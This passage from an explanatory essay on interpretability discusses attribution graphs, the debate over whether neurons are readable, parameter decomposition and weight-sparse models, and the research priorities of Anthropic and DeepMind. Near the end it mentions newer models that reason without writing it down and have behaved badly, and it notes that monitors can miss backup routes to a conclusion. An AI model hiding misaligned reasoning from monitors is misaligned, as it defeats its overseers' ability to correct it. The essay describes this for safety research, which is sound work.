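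That estimate is about two years old and concerns autoencoders, not transcoders. Attribution graphs also add the missing part back as error nodes, so their totals remain correct. But an error node is an unlabeled vector. It could contain a little more of the Texas step or a separate route to Austin, and the graph would look the same.

Errors also accumulate along a chain. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method works poorly on long internal chains of reasoning, long prompts and obscure entities. The method is therefore most likely to produce a readable graph when the computation is a short chain of clear steps, so its successes probably make models look more modular than they are.

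A graph also contains only active features. Answering "Austin" may partly involve suppressing the answer "Texas", as the "say a capital" neuron in Llama suggests. If one step switches off a "say Texas" feature completely, the graph omits both the feature and the step's effect on it.

Because a graph takes attention as given, it would also omit how the rule-locating heads find the right rule, and this matters most in the logic problem.

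Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before normalisation, the score that decides how much position q attends to position k is

score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is a scaling dimension. If each activation is roughly a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

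score(q, k) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) w(i, j)

The head's weights determine w(i, j). Suppose a feature for needing a state is 2 at "is", a Texas feature is 3 at "Dallas", and w for the pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for attending from "is" to "Dallas". This explains where the head attends using features the model computed earlier, which a researcher can trace back in turn.

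Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies key and query features to multiple-choice questions in which harmful content interfered with a model's answers. Steering a single feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, but an effect of that size suggests that graphs with fixed attention can miss a decisive part of a computation. But the explanations can be long, because with a hundred active features at each of two positions, a single attention score is a sum of ten thousand terms.

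A graph of one prompt also does not show whether the model has a general procedure. One could instead read the connections between features from the weights alone. But superposition makes features overlap, so many pairs of features have sizeable connections that never matter because the two are never active together. Identifying the connections that matter requires data about which features occur together, so the map still depends on the choice of prompts.

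### Neurons and learned features

Researchers use learned features because they expect superposition to make neurons unreadable. Readable neurons would have a large advantage because they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves.

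The difference matters because the nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons together would change what the MLP computes. A matrix then mixes all the neurons into an output vector. Rotating that vector, and undoing the rotation in every later component that reads it, would not change the model's behaviour. Training is therefore less likely to align the output's individual entries with concepts.

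On grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues removed that difference by changing how they scored each neuron's importance. They replaced an average of gradients over a path between two inputs, which is noisy in deep models, with the single linearised gradient they also used on the Dallas question. The new method produced the circuit of about 200 neurons described in the first section, which is about as small and faithful as the circuits made of features.

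Starting from the thousand most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. A behaviour can therefore depend on few neurons and still involve too many interactions for a person to follow. The agreement task is also close to a single step, so the result does not show that neurons separate the steps of a chain equally well.

Two flaws in learned features can distort the verdict on whether steps have separate circuits. In *splitting*, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, so "Texas" might become separate features for Texan cities, politics and sport. Ablating only one would leave the others active, and the step would look redundant. In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one covers the case. A "US state" feature might not activate for Texas, which would make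 the model appear to use different parts for different states. With neurons, superposition can have the opposite effect, making unrelated tasks appear to share a part.

### The argument that neurons are already legible

The seriousness of that problem came into dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI.

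Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts. Cammarata now attributes the response to a V shape that both contain. A circuit in the same network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found nothing that read those neurons in combination.

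Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories instead of the mix of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

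Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent oddities made sense in light of what the neuron had detected earlier. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single function.

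*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 2.9 per cent.

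Bushnaq measures damage by converting a rise in loss into the equivalent cut in training compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as an early study of language models found, the 2.9 per cent rise is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. Newer formulas, which include a floor below which loss cannot fall, would make the damage larger. The damage is still much less than Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder. But average loss may hide damage to reasoning, which the Goodfire team had to restore separately using a class of activations it calls double-negative.

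The team also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but even a vague description might be enough for that. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This reversed 73 per cent of the ablation damage that the best possible simulation could have reversed. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

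inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, keeping just enough neurons to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
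| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Goodfire's model kept less than 8 per cent, or about 18 per cent counting an extra expert that processes every token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

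Preserving predictions on text in general takes 286,000 neurons for each token. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, no one could read an explanation that long. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as the agreement circuit did.

Other critics doubted the broader conclusion. Newsroom America (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01 per cent. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it called for a major change of view. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

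How neurons combine matters most for multi-step reasoning. A neuron that responds to Texas can be fully interpretable and still take part in hundreds of computations, and its label does not show which other neurons turn Texas into Austin. If the neurons are as clean as Goodfire claims, ablating the Texas ones should do little harm to unrelated abilities. That would remove one obstacle to the selective-damage test, though the step from Texas to Austin could still fail it.

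Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because its services are more valuable if people can read models directly. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic has backed, for more than $5 billion. The same outlet's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire among four organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models from inside OpenAI. Another is Transluce, where Arora and colleagues did their work on neurons. These ties are a reason to give extra weight to tests that outsiders can repeat on open models.

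### Splitting the weights

Neurons and learned features describe a model's activations on a particular input. The parts that carry out a step are in the weights, which stay the same for every input. Parameter decomposition divides those weights into components and looks for the few that each input requires.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. A later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

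W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and writes that amount of u_c to its output. There are many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for a good split. It trains a small network to estimate how important each component is on input x, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each component by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

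where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 ends up at any strength from absent to full. Training requires the model's output to stay the same despite this, and penalises the total importance, so that the model needs as few components as possible on each input.

The random strengths make it possible to detect unneeded components that cancel each other out. Removing both components in such a pair would leave the output unchanged, so a test that only switched off everything unneeded would pass them. Scaling one to 0.9 and the other to 0.2 breaks the cancellation and changes the output.

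This is close to a direct test of selective damage. If one component carries the link from Dallas to Texas, its importance should be high for the Dallas question and near zero for "The capital of Texas is". An importance near zero implies that ablating the component on that prompt does no harm. The method can also represent superposition, since a matrix may have more components than dimensions. But a step spread over several layers appears as several components, which researchers have to group afterwards.

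The first two papers tested toy models with known mechanisms. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs extended the method to transformers. The method recovered the expected two-step induction circuit in a small network trained to continue repeated sequences, without being given the steps in advance. In GPT-2 small, they found components for concepts such as golf and basketball. Finding a component for a sport is much easier than separating two steps of factual recall, so the induction result is more relevant here, although that network's mechanism was already known.

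### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can train a model whose own units are easier to follow, instead of searching for better units in an existing model. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

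They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could perform each task in a set of simple tasks, one task at a time. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the bottom layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. In a much higher layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit works with the rest of the model ablated, and the model fails without it. Separate parts, connected through the residual stream, clearly carry out the successive steps. As with induction, though, neither step recalls a fact.

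These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between capability and legibility, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is thousands of times fewer than a large language model has.

The result shows that a compact circuit is possible, but not that ordinary models contain one. A dense model might use the same two steps but spread each over many neurons, in which case better units of analysis should reveal them. It might instead use dozens of partial rules that sparse training happens to prevent. Gao and colleagues trained maps between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one, so that a change to an interpretable part of the sparse model could carry over to the dense one. They describe the results as preliminary.

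### How much decomposition is needed

Researchers who expect better units to reveal modules can point to cases where this has happened. Arithmetic looked like a bag of heuristics in individual neurons, but many of those heuristics turned out to be readouts of a few periodic features. Agreement circuits shrank a hundredfold when Arora and colleagues examined activations one matrix earlier. But this position is hard to refute, because any failure to find modules can be blamed on the current units. It also needs a way to choose between decompositions when several equally faithful circuits share almost no parts. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), who once thought that where one circuit ends and another begins was a detail to settle later, now considers it the main problem.

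Others doubt that a short description always exists. No rule gives a city's state from its name, so a complete account of how a model gets from cities to states may be almost as long as the list of cities. The way the model then uses the result can still be simple, and the successful swaps of states and countries suggest that it often is.

The choice of prompts also affects this argument. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but notes that the field began partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Units that account for ordinary text may not account for the unusual prompts on which such behaviour appears. In multi-step reasoning, for example, units might separate the steps for Dallas and Oakland but not for pairs of facts that the model has never had to combine.

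Two of the leading research groups have decided they can do useful work without a full decomposition. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for developing AI safely, choose those where its skills gave it an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. Earlier that year, the team had reported that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse features did.

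Anthropic's team, which produced the Dallas graph, described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now prioritises work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research, some of it at higher levels of abstraction than individual mechanisms.

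Lindsey's reasons for changing priorities are mainly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and several have behaved badly in ways that need explaining. These reasons would hold even if modules exist, so the change provides little evidence about whether they do.

How much researchers need to decompose a computation depends on their purpose. To detect that a model is representing Texas, a monitor only needs to decode Texas. Guaranteeing that a model cannot reach a conclusion is much harder, because researchers would have to find every route to it, including direct routes and any backups that take over when they block the first route.
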